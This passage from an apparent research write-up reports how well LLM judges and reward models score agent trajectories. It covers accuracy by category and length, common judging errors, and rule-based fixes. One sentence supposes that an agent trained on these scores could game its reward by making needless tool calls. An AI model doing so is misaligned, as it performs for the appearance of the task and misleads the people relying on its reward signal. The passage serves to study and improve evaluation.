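| Qwen-Plus (judge) | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (judge) | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 (judge) | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |

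Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy of the evaluators, but it was still wrong in three pairs out of ten. Accuracy also varied widely by category. GPT-5 did best on safety but worse than guessing on hard planning. The reward models that output a score were close to chance on safety but competitive on error recovery, perhaps because error messages in the text are easy to spot. The safety category has only 51 pairs, so its figures could easily be off by five points or more. All these evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

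Accuracy held steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for the judges, which read two trajectories at once. But no trajectory in the dataset exceeds 30,000 tokens, so only pairs can pass 32,000, and probably few do.

The mistakes are more instructive than the totals, and most involve a failure to use history:

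- **Outdated requirements.** A user changes the request halfway through, and the evaluator prefers the agent that completed the original plan.
- **Blind retries.** After a tool call fails, one agent repeats exactly the same call and another fixes the problem. Evaluators often gave credit for the retry itself.
- **Late safety violations.** An agent behaves well for many turns and then does something harmful. The good turns seem to outweigh the violation, as they would in a sum.
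- **Visible effort.** Evaluators preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly.

An agent trained on such scores could raise its reward by calling tools it doesn't need, much as a model can pad an answer with words. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when a language model scores a trajectory during training without another to compare it with.

Some of these errors take very little memory to catch. One bit recording whether the agent has called the flight tool is enough to reject a false claim to have checked, and a stored copy of the last failed call is enough to detect a blind retry. A developer could write these rules as small reward machines and combine their output with the learned score. Errors involving outdated requirements are harder to catch, because a program must first identify from the conversation which requirement has changed.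 Reading the whole prefix should help most with these errors, but no evaluator reached 70% on the hard multi-turn planning tasks.
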